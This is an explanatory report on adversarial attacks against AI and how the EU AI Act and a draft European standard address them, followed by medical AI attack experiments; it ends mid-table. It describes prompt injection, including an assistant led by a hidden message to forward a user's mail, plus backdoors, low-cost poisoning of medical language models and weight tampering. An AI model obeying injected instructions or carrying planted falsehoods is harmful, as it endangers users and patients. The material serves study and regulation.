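# Regulating adversarial attacks on AI in health care, vehicles and national security: the rules, their gaps and the case for multidisciplinary work

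## What an adversarial attack is, and which kinds of rule can address it

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail or misbehave by exploiting how it learns or processes its inputs. Most AI systems today use machine learning, in which a program adjusts many internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match a large set of examples, rather than following rules written by developers. The resulting model can interpret a chest scan, recognise a road sign or pick out a vehicle in a drone's video. It can also fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person, and someone who knows how to find those inputs can cause the failure on purpose.

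Adversarial attacks are older than the current wave of AI. In 2004 researchers showed that senders could craft messages to get past simple spam filters, and in 2013 two teams independently found an effective way to craft inputs that fool neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition. Hospitals, carmakers and armed forces have since adopted such models, and each field has its own regulators and testing practices. What regulators can do about these attacks depends largely on the kind of weakness involved.

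### Four attacks

The usual reference vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. In mid-November 2026, NIST's publication page still listed the March 2025 edition as final, with no successor. Four of the report's categories matter most here.

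Evasion is an attack on a trained model through its inputs. In the laboratory version, the attacker creates an adversarial example by altering an image so slightly that nobody notices. Everyday evasion is cruder. ID.me, which checks identities for US state benefit offices, found more than 80,000 attempts to trick its checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks or showing pictures of somebody else. Federal prosecutors later said a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's system as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

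Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail, whose spam filter kept learning from incoming mail, in the hope of changing what it treated as spam. A subtler form of poisoning plants a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until its input contains a mark the attacker chose, such as a small patch in an image.

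Prompt injection hides instructions in the text or images that a language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) reads, so that the model follows them. For example, a stranger might send a message to someone who uses an assistant program to summarise their email. The message contains an order to forward the user's other mail to an outside address, and the program carries it out. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it processes as one run of text.

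Model theft, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, means reconstructing a model from the outside. A customer of a paid image-recognition service can send it pictures, record the answers and train a copy on them. The copy's weights will differ from the original's, but it can perform about as well. Attackers often want the copy mainly to rehearse other attacks on it.

Attackers differ in what they can see. Someone who can inspect a model's weights can calculate a damaging change directly. Someone who cannot may probe the model with queries (recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000) or build the attack on a similar model and then use it on the real one, which is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks often work because models that learn the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. Keeping a model secret therefore makes attacks harder but does not rule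 them out.

### The arithmetic of a small change

Write x for an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An adversarial example is then

x′ = x + d, with no element of d larger than e in size

where d is the list of changes and e caps the change to any single pixel. (Researchers usually write e as the Greek letter epsilon.)

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, with a score above zero meaning "cat". Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and the weights average 0.05 in size, some positive and some negative. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.01, a hundredth of the range from black to white, so they brighten every pixel that has a positive weight by that amount and darken every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.05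 = 0.0005 on average, and all 10,000 together raise it by 5. In logistic regression, a common method for turning scores into probabilities, raising the score from −2.5 to +2.5 raises the estimated probability of "cat" from about 8% to about 92%. A viewer would not notice the changes to the picture.

In general the score moves by e × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. This derivation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A photograph has so many pixels that the score can move a lot even when the cap e is tiny.

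Deep networks are more complicated, and the same build-up may not be why they fail. The linear explanation assumes that, near any one image, a network behaves almost like the simple classifier. The measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this by showing that a network's response bends more along the attack's direction than along a random one. Another explanation is that models pick up patterns that do predict the right answer but that people cannot perceive, so an attacker can alter those patterns without being noticed. The worked example proves that imperceptible changes can add up to a large one, but not that this is why deep networks are vulnerable. Researchers have not agreed on the cause, which is part of why they have not agreed on a solution.

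### No line of code to fix

A programmer who finds an ordinary software bug can usually point to the lines that cause it, change them and send out an update. The cat classifier has no such line. Each of its 10,000 weights helps it to sort ordinary pictures correctly, the weakness lies in their sum, and resetting any one of them takes about 0.0005 off the attack. (Whether companies should still run these weaknesses through the reporting and patching routines of ordinary cybersecurity is a live dispute.)

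Developers can use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model while it is still learning and feed the resulting examples back to it with the correct labels. They can also use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input and takes the most likely answer. This method comes with a mathematical guarantee against changes below a certain size. Formal verification proves properties of the network itself, but it is hard to apply to large networks. Vassilev and colleagues regard these as the defences that have held up best, but all of them reduce accuracy, add computing time or both.

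How much accuracy? Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended image classifiers with undefended ones. The defended models come from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks. In the three settings that cap the change to each pixel, as in the formula above, the averages were these:

| Image set and cap (e) | Defended models | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Best undefended model, normal images | Average loss against a similar undefended design |
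|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairest measure of how much the defence itself reduces performance, since the best undefended models also differ in design and sometimes in training data. About half of the matches in that column use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the identical one.

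The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the list classifies 93.6% of normal images correctly and 75.28% under attack, while the best undefended model gets about 99.5% of normal images right. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten everyday categories, so these figures can't be used as error rates for medicine or driving. The list is also older than its analysis, and its newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. Still, in each setting, the defended models' average accuracy on normal images was lower than that of every undefended benchmark Bunzel tried.

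The 75% figure is for attacks that stay under the cap, which a sticker or a wig does not. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the researchers counted the worst result across the attack types, accuracy dropped below random guessing. Defences also have a poor record against opponents who adapt. Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, got round 13 published defences with attacks designed for each. Researchers keep proposing new defences, including one in the September 2026 paper *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (purification means cleaning an input before the model processes it). AutoAttack, a battery of attacks, remains the standard test there, so a good score is still weak evidence of how a defence would handle other kinds of attack.

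There is no comparable ranking for language models. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current measures do not fully protect against prompt injection, and suggest that designers assume it will happen and limit what the model can access. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompts will trigger it. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, February 2026) reviews 78 studies and concludes that no single defence covers every layer of an agentic system, meaning one that perceives, decides and acts in a loop. Its own experiments were two well-known attacks on image classifiers, and it presents the threats to an agent's decisions and actions as hypotheses.

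### Chance and intent

Engineers who certify a brake or an infusion pump rely largely on failure rates. Parts wear out, dust settles on a sensor, or a bit flips in memory, and enough hours of testing show how often these things happen. The product passes if dangerous failures are rare enough.

If each of the 10,000 pixels instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel. When every weight is exactly 0.05 in size, the typical net shift is 0.01 × 0.05 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. Random changes would match the attack only if all 10,000 went the right way, and the odds against that are a number with more than 3,000 digits to one. Engineers could therefore test this classifier with random noise for as long as they liked, never see the failure, and conclude in good faith that it was safe.

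Backup systems lose some of their value for the same reason. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand trials and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. An attacker can make the failures coincide. Attacks transfer between models, and researchers have built attacks on several kinds of input at once, such as the image and the text that a model combines.

Planning only for the mathematical worst case can also mislead. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. A company that hardened its model only against optimised pixel changes would have prepared for an attack that none of these fraudsters used. A regulator therefore needs to know how much the cheapest workable attack costs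 and who would gain from it, which neither a failure rate nor a score under AutoAttack shows.

### Six kinds of rule

A binding law places duties on companies and lets an authority penalise those that breach them. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems, the class that carries its strictest product duties, to be resilient against attacks on the model itself. Lawmakers have to choose words that will outlast any one technique, and those words can set requirements that engineers don't know how to meet. *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology*, a 2025 opinion piece from the University of Edinburgh, argues that "resilient", taken at face value, sets an impossibly high bar.

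Technical standards turn such a word into threats to consider, tests to run and records to keep. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but law can give it weight. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft that the European standards bodies released for comment in May 2026, would support the AI Act in this way. The draft states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and aims for an appropriate level of protection instead.

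Guidance is advice that an agency publishes but nobody has to follow. NIST notes that its taxonomy is voluntary and has no force of law. Guidance has more influence when the agency also decides which products may be sold, because a company that ignores it can expect questions from that agency.

In Europe and many other places, a carmaker cannot sell a new model until an authority has certified it. This process, called type approval, has the advantage of checking a model before anyone drives it. But the authority examines the model at one point in time, and attackers keep developing new adversarial attacks afterwards.

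A recall applies to products that people already own. If a safety defect is found, the maker has to repair, replace or withdraw them, even if they met every rule when they went on sale. For an AI system, this raises the questions of whether a weakness that appears only under deliberate attack counts as a defect, and how the maker would repair it if retraining makes the model less accurate for everyone.

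Liability applies last, after someone has been harmed and a court or an insurer has to decide who pays. Liability rules don't have to list attacks in advance, which helps because new attacks keep appearing, and the risk of having to pay gives companies a reason to take care. But the injured person usually has to show what went wrong, and an investigator may be unable to see a change of one hundredth in each pixel.

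## The EU AI Act's rule on adversarial attacks and its draft standard

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resistant to adversarial attacks. The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but this part of it is not yet binding and will not apply directly to cars.

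### What the clause requires

A high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these problems:

- data poisoning
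- model poisoning, which means tampering with a ready-made component that goes into training
- adversarial examples, or evasion
- confidentiality attacks, which extract private data or the model itself
- "model flaws", which the Act does not define

Prompt injection is missing from the list, but the general duty still covers it, since hidden instructions alter a system's outputs.

Article 15(5) contains no test, threshold or description of the attacker that would settle how robust a system must be. For example, a company that sells software to find tumours in chest scans cannot tell from it whether the software must withstand changes of one hundredth or four hundredths per pixel, whether to assume the attacker has a copy of the weights, or whether one attack in twenty may succeed or only one in a thousand.

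The neighbouring provisions make the gap look odd. Article 15(4), on ordinary errors and faults, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Article 15(5) requires them to be "resilient", and softens this only in the next sentence, with the word "appropriate". That word is the best answer to the University of Edinburgh piece's complaint about an impossibly high bar. Article 15(2) tells the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but not for cybersecurity, the heading under which the Act puts attacks. Yet Article 55 requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, so the drafters were able to require a test when they wanted one.

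Article 13 requires providers to state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested the system. But two companies can test against different attackers, and a hospital choosing between their products could not then compare the figures, even if both companies reported honestly.

It is also unclear whether Article 15(5), which refers to "unauthorised third parties", covers a clinic that retouches its own scans to claim a higher payment from an insurer. The clinic is the software's customer and has the right to use it.

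### The draft standard

Most of the detail should come from prEN 18282, the draft European standard from CEN and CENELEC on cybersecurity for AI systems. They sent it out for comment in May 2026, and DIN, Germany's standards institute, took comments on it until 15 July. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027. Even then, following the standard won't give a company a presumption of compliance until the standard is cited in the Official Journal.

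The comments may not change the first edition much. CEN and CENELEC (2025) said in October 2025 that standards from their joint AI committee, which wrote this draft, can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version. The two bodies called this an exceptional and temporary measure to meet the urgent demand for AI standards.

A provider following the draft first describes where and how the system runs and which parts of it need protection, such as the training data and the model itself. It then identifies the weaknesses specific to AI, the threats that could exploit them and the resulting risks. Finally, it chooses measures, tests them and documents the whole process, including what users need to know. Risk here combines the size of a possible loss with the probability of the incident. This usual formula is hard to apply to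 attacks, because nobody can estimate their probability from a failure rate.

For each kind of attack in Article 15(5), the draft has separate entries under prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Detecting means spotting an attack or attempted attack by monitoring the system during training and use. Controlling means limiting the consequences over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk.

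Someone could add scans with false labels to the data that a hospital's model keeps learning from. To guard against this, the hospital could restrict who may add scans (prevent) and compare each new batch with older data (detect). If it finds a problem, it could halt the retraining (respond) and go back to a clean copy of the model (resolve). In the meantime, a radiologist could check every result (control).

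Evasion fits this scheme less well than poisoning. A provider can go back to a clean copy after poisoning, but a model open to adversarial examples was probably open to them from the start, and adversarial training only partly fixes this. Providers will therefore find it hard to claim honestly that they can "resolve" evasion attacks. Much of the protection will have to come from detection and from controls such as a second reader who doesn't rely on the model.

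The draft goes further than the Act on language models. It defines direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives the system instructions, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants them in a document or web page. It also has a part on generative models and extends data poisoning to cover material that a trained model looks up during use. But it defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a normal one, which excludes a wig or a mask. The draft's definition of evasion has no such limit, so a careful provider would test for wigs too, but a less careful one could apply the narrower definition to "adversarial testing" and skip them.

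#### Testing and acceptance

The testing clause takes up about four of the document's more than fifty pages. It covers poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, the exploitation of flaws and red-teaming, in which a team plays the attacker, as well as the events in a system's life that trigger testing. The part on adversarial testing has headings for identifying the relevant attacks, for designing and running the tests, and for assumptions about what the attacker knows.

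A provider who assumes that attackers will never see the model's weights can leave out the strongest tests, which use them, and report better results. Even if the assumption is true on the day of the test, it offers no protection if the weights later leak or a transfer attack works.

The acceptance criteria, which bear on when a result is good enough, take up less than a page. That is too little space for numerical pass marks for every system the standard covers, from exam-marking software to surgical robots, and the standard probably shouldn't try to set them. According to its scope, the standard provides objective criteria for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves "a given vulnerability-related goal", but the provider has to set that goal from its own analysis of its circumstances and risks. How much risk is acceptable then depends on the provider's wider risk management, which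 is covered by a separate draft standard, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The German comment period for that draft ran until 11 November 2026, almost four months after comments closed on the cybersecurity draft.

The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in the technical documentation. The standard needs an exception like this because requiring formal verification, for example, would in practice exclude large networks.

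Whether anyone outside the company reviews the justification depends on the type of system, though. Most medical software that helps with a diagnosis goes to a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to check products before sale, and its reviewers can challenge the justification. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, assess their own systems, so the justification may go unseen outside the company until an authority asks for it.

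Private bodies write harmonised standards, which serve some of the functions of legislation. DIN sells the draft cybersecurity standard for €149.80 or more. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how these bodies develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

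### Can the same model pass and fail?

In *Auto-ART*, the independent researcher Abhijit Talluri criticizes Article 15 for naming adversarial examples and poisoning without specifying how to evaluate a system against them. Talluri argues that the same model can therefore look robust or vulnerable depending on the test.

The evidence comes from Talluri's tests of ten image classifiers on the RobustBench list. The standard test caps how much an attacker can change each pixel, and Talluri also tried other kinds of attack. One kind caps the total change across the image instead, so the attacker can alter a few pixels heavily. All four models that Talluri profiled in detail did worst against this kind. When Talluri took each model's worst result across the different kinds of attack, accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than in the standard test.

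The drop's significance for a regulator would depend on the pass mark. The paper reports only the average drop, so the last column below assumes that every model lost exactly 23.5 points.

| Pass mark (accuracy under attack) | Models passing the standard test | Models passing the worst-case test |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 45% | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 50% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With a 50% pass mark, either nine of the ten models comply or none does, depending only on which attacks the tester chooses. Talluri's own example is less dramatic than it sounds, because a model that scores 70.69% on the standard test would still pass the example's 40% mark with about 47%.

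The ten models were trained on tiny pictures, and the result depends on how large a change the tester allows, since large enough changes can make any model fail. Some of Talluri's settings let every pixel shift by 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white, which anybody would notice. But this dependence supports the criticism, because Article 15(5) doesn't indicate how large a change a system has to survive.

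Developers who choose their own tests also tend to overrate their models, even when they are honest. Talluri recounts that when AutoAttack's inventors retested more than 50 defended models in 2020, all but one scored lower than before, often by more than ten points.

Defenders of the Act's wording can reply that methods change too fast to write into law. EU legislators negotiated the AI Act between 2021 and 2024. If they had required testing with AutoAttack, a reasonable choice at the time, companies could now comply by passing a test that a later attack has beaten on 16 of 20 defended models, a result Talluri also cites. Requiring mathematical proof instead would not fully solve the problem, because researchers have found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

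EU product law sets the goal in the statute and leaves the method to a standard. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, works this way. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) quotes Sandra Feliciano, who chairs the group responsible for those standards, as saying that the law sets out what manufacturers must achieve but not how. The first standard supporting the law came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

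The reply is right about naming a method, but it doesn't justify leaving out everything else. Standards are slow too. The AI Act became law in 2024, its cybersecurity draft went out for comment in May 2026, and the comments may not be addressed until a second edition. A description of the attacker stays accurate much longer than a list of attacks. Legislators could have told providers to assume that the attacker knows the model's design and can query it freely, and to publish the date, method and result of their latest test. A new attack would not make either instruction obsolete. Article 13 already partly covers the second.

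Much of Talluri's criticism will no longer apply if the final standard uses the draft's heading on attacker knowledge to set a minimum attacker for all providers. But if each provider may choose its own attacker, the criticism will still hold, and the provider will also get a presumption of compliance.

### Which products the clause reaches

AI in a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if the product's own safety law requires an outside check. Annex I to the Act lists those product laws in two very different sections.

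Section A contains the laws on medical devices, diagnostic tests, toys, lifts and several other products, and the Act applies directly to these products. A notified body that examines a scan-reading program under medical device law will also have to check it against Article 15 in the same assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets existing notified bodies do this if they are found competent, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It also adds a list of codes for the types of AI that a body is qualified to assess, such as systems that process images and video. A body with years of experience in clinical evidence may not be able to judge an adversarial test, and a code alone won't show that it can.

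Section B contains the laws on road vehicles, aircraft, railways and ship equipment. Only a few articles of the Act apply to AI systems covered by these laws, and Article 15 is not one of them. Those that do apply classify systems, let member states permit real-world trials, and amend the sector laws. The amendments require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes new rules under those laws. Carmakers will therefore face a requirement like Article 15(5) only if the Commission adds one to the vehicle rules. According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, the sector laws are expected to incorporate matching requirements "in due course", but it gives no date.

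The same regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect those of the AI Act. These must apply by 2 August 2028, and there is no comparable deadline for cars. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

### Later dates and narrower duties

The European Parliament and Council also postponed the high-risk duties:

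| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because the standards, guidance and national oversight authorities were not ready on time, and applying the duties without them risked a significant increase in costs. The draft cybersecurity standard for Article 15(5) went out for comment less than three months before the duty would first have applied.

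Critics attacked the change from both sides. When the Commission proposed it in November 2025, Agustín Reyna of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Euronews (2025) that it amounted to deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* presents a joint analysis by civil society groups, which argues that the Commission should have worked on standards, guidance and enforcement instead of reopening a law whose main safeguards had not begun to apply. The legal commentary site Jean Monnet Saar objected to piecemeal changes so technical that even scholars of the field struggle to interpret them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only given Brussels more time.

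On attacks, Raposo is largely right that the problem remains, because the regulation changed the date but not the wording of Article 15(5). The civil society groups also have a point, since the Commission itself requested the standards whose lateness became the reason for the delay. Still, enforcing the clause in August 2026 would have meant fining companies over a word whose practical meaning nobody had settled. The delay is easier to defend for this clause than for duties that companies could meet without a technical standard, such as writing honest instructions for use.

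The delay is also longer for some systems, because the Act will not apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. One unit is enough to qualify, so a company that lawfully sells a single copy of a scan-reading model in July 2028 can go on selling that model for years without meeting Article 15(5). Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and whether public hospitals count as public authorities may matter a good deal.

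This arrangement could discourage the work that Article 15(5) is supposed to encourage. Suppose researchers publish a new attack in 2029 and the company wants to retrain its model to resist it. If the retraining counts as a significant design change, the company has to bring the whole system up to the Act's requirements. It doesn't have to do so if it leaves the weakness alone.

The duty itself could also be narrowed. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts, secondary rules that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts can limit particular duties, including those in Article 15, for Section A products where the product's own law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall.

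EU medical device law requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account, but it doesn't mention adversarial examples or poisoned training data. The 2026 regulation's preamble lists vulnerability to third-party attacks among the AI risks that the Act addresses as a complement to product law. Both facts count against limiting Article 15(5) for medical devices. But the legal test compares levels of protection, so a product law could pass it without naming the same attacks.

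The regulation also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A feature might seem to be only a convenience if the provider considers just its ordinary errors, but it could be dangerous if an attacker can choose how it fails. The text does not distinguish accidental failures from deliberate ones, so the better reading is that both count. This does not affect software that is itself a medical device, like the tumour detector, because it doesn't need to be a component of anything.

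### The Cyber Resilience Act and its exclusions

The 2026 regulation added to the AI Act a shortcut that already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act. If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its conditions, the AI Act treats it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, which certifies that the product meets the law, demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. A company therefore shouldn't be able to use the shortcut to ignore adversarial examples, even though the Cyber Resilience Act's list of essential requirements doesn't name them.

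At least one requirement on that list fits machine learning badly. Products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, but nearly every neural network that classifies images is known to have adversarial examples. Read literally, the requirement could keep most of these networks off the market. It makes more sense if a vulnerability counts as exploitable only when someone could use it in practical conditions, which again depends on the assumed attacker.

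The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover most products in medicine, road transport and defence. Article 2 excludes products under the EU's medical device and diagnostic test regulations, products under its vehicle safety regulation, and products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence.

Because of the exclusion, medical device manufacturers cannot use the shortcut and have to show compliance with Article 15 itself. If the Official Journal cites prEN 18282, following that standard will be the obvious way to do so. This might be an advantage, since the assessor would work from a document about attacks on AI instead of one about connected products in general.

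Cars fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and Article 15 of the AI Act applies to them only indirectly, so their protection against attacks depends on vehicle rules. A targeting system built only for armed forces falls outside both laws because both have military exclusions. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes a military product only if it was developed or modified exclusively for that purpose, so a drone that a company sells to both farmers and armies, without modifying it for the armies, stays under that Act.

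Until August 2028, a company can sell the tumour detector across the EU without meeting any binding requirement that mentions adversarial examples, although the Act that contains one has been in force since 2024.

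## Attacks on medical AI in experiments

How much that gap matters depends on whether anyone could and would attack a tumour detector. Experiments since 2018 leave little doubt that someone with the right access can make medical models fail. There is much less evidence on whether criminals would bother, which depends on money and on what else they could do with the same access.

### Scans, skin photographs and insurance claims

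In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three image classifiers modelled on the best published ones. One was for detecting diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) in photographs of the retina, one for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in close-up photographs of skin.

The researchers changed each pixel of the test images by at most 0.02 (e), a difference they could not see. In some runs they calculated the changes from the weights of the model under attack. In others they used a transfer attack, built on a second model of the same design. They also tried a patch, a visible blotch that an attacker can design once and add to any picture. The table gives the share of images that each classifier still got right.

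| Test images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, using the model's weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, transfer attack | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, transfer attack | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch taken from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each classifier chooses between two answers, so a score of zero means that the attacker determines the answer every time. In the control (bottom row), adding a piece of an ordinary picture lowered the scores, but much less than adding a patch designed to deceive the classifier.

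These were research models, and in the transfer runs the attacker used exactly the same design as the target model. Finlayson and colleagues think a real attacker could guess the design, because most published medical classifiers start from the same few general-purpose networks. They judged for themselves that the altered images looked normal. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021) showed adversarial images to human readers, but it covered only one diagnostic model and did not establish how such images affect radiologists' own diagnoses.

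A 2019 article in *Science* made the work well known, as much for its account of who would carry out such attacks as for its numbers. Many American doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and one Florida dermatologist went to prison for 22 years after performing more than three thousand unnecessary ones. If an insurer tried to prevent such fraud by paying for skin surgery only when a model confirmed the diagnosis from a photograph, a dishonest doctor could alter the photograph. An insurer could alter mildly positive eye images to avoid paying for surgery that the rules would oblige it to cover. A drug company could alter images in a clinical trial so that a model measured the tumours as smaller. It would have a financial motive, since the median cancer drug in one study had earned $1.67 billion within four years of approval.

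An insurer can catch a doctor who submits someone else's melanoma image by comparing it with the patient's earlier images, because retinas, X-rays and patches of skin are nearly as individual as fingerprints. An adversarial image is still the patient's own, so it would pass this check. A careful fraudulent doctor would also alter images only in borderline cases, where specialists disagree anyway and a second opinion proves little.

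All of these attackers are entitled to handle the images, so the EU AI Act's clause on attacks may not cover them. Finlayson and colleagues offered the schemes as hypothetical examples, set in a future where insurers and regulators rely on such models. They prefer a practical defence in which the camera or scanner, when it takes the picture, would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor could check the code later. A hash doesn't protect against a patch on the lens, because the patch alters the picture before the camera computes the hash.

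### Plausible lies in a questionnaire

Health measurements are harder to alter unnoticed than pixels, because a nurse will notice a blood pressure of 400. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, tried to overcome this difficulty in attacking a research system that decides which health question to ask next and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. Liu ran the system on 182,630 records from a US health survey.

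Liu wrote 247 rules to keep the altered answers believable. For example, a pregnant patient must be a woman between 15 and 50, and a patient with diabetes must have raised glucose. By these rules, 97.6% of the altered records were clinically plausible. Between 33% and 65% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the method, and AutoAttack was the most effective.

Some of the rules exclude cases that occur in real life. One requires anyone with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to have smoked or been exposed to the cause at work, though neither is true of some patients. If anything, this understates the danger, since an attacker in a real clinic would have more options. A clinician who did not know the patient would probably see nothing wrong with one of these records, but one who did might.

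The attacker in the experiment knew everything about the model, including its weights, and I doubt that many real attackers would. A patient can lie on a form without that knowledge or any mathematics, but access to the model lets an attacker find out which lies change the result.

### Poisoned training text

Someone who can't access a model or its inputs can still publish web pages that a developer may later collect as training text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this on The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers use to train language models. They picked 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication, used GPT-3.5 to write false articles about them, replaced some of the real text with these articles and trained models on the result.

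The attacks required little text and little money. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the researchers' figures for vaccines. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), or 0.001%, and harmful output rose by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports their estimate that attacking a larger model, trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100.

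A rise of 4.8% is small, but the usual checks would have missed it because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. Neither careful prompting nor further training removed the problem.

Alber and colleagues found a partial defence, which screens what the model writes. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks the claimed relationships between them against a knowledge graph, a database of established links between medical concepts such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harm caught with the share of alarms that were justified, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one alarm in five was false. That proportion would be higher where harmful answers are rarer than they were in the test.

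This attack requires no access to the model. But the researchers put the false articles into the dataset themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how many planted web pages would survive a developer's filtering. The targets were models trained for the study, not GPT-4 or LLaMA 2 as a summary from NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital, suggests. A doctor who knew the subject could spot a false answer, but nothing in the answer would show that somebody had planted the error.

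Tampering with the finished model is more precise. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes changing 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false medical facts, with no loss of performance on other biomedical tasks. The attacker then has to get a hospital to install the altered copy. This is more plausible because, as Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, privacy rules push many health systems towards free models that they can download and run themselves.

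### Hidden instructions

Poisoning is slow and may fail. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026), prompt injection is often the more pressing risk for tools that look up documents or take actions.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tried it on images from 18 patients, all with confirmed and clearly visible cancers. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, endoscopy, tissue slides and photographs of melanomas. In 594 attacks, the researchers placed an instruction to report a healthy organ in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it. The targets were four commercial models, which missed this share of the cancers:

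| Model | No attack | With a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
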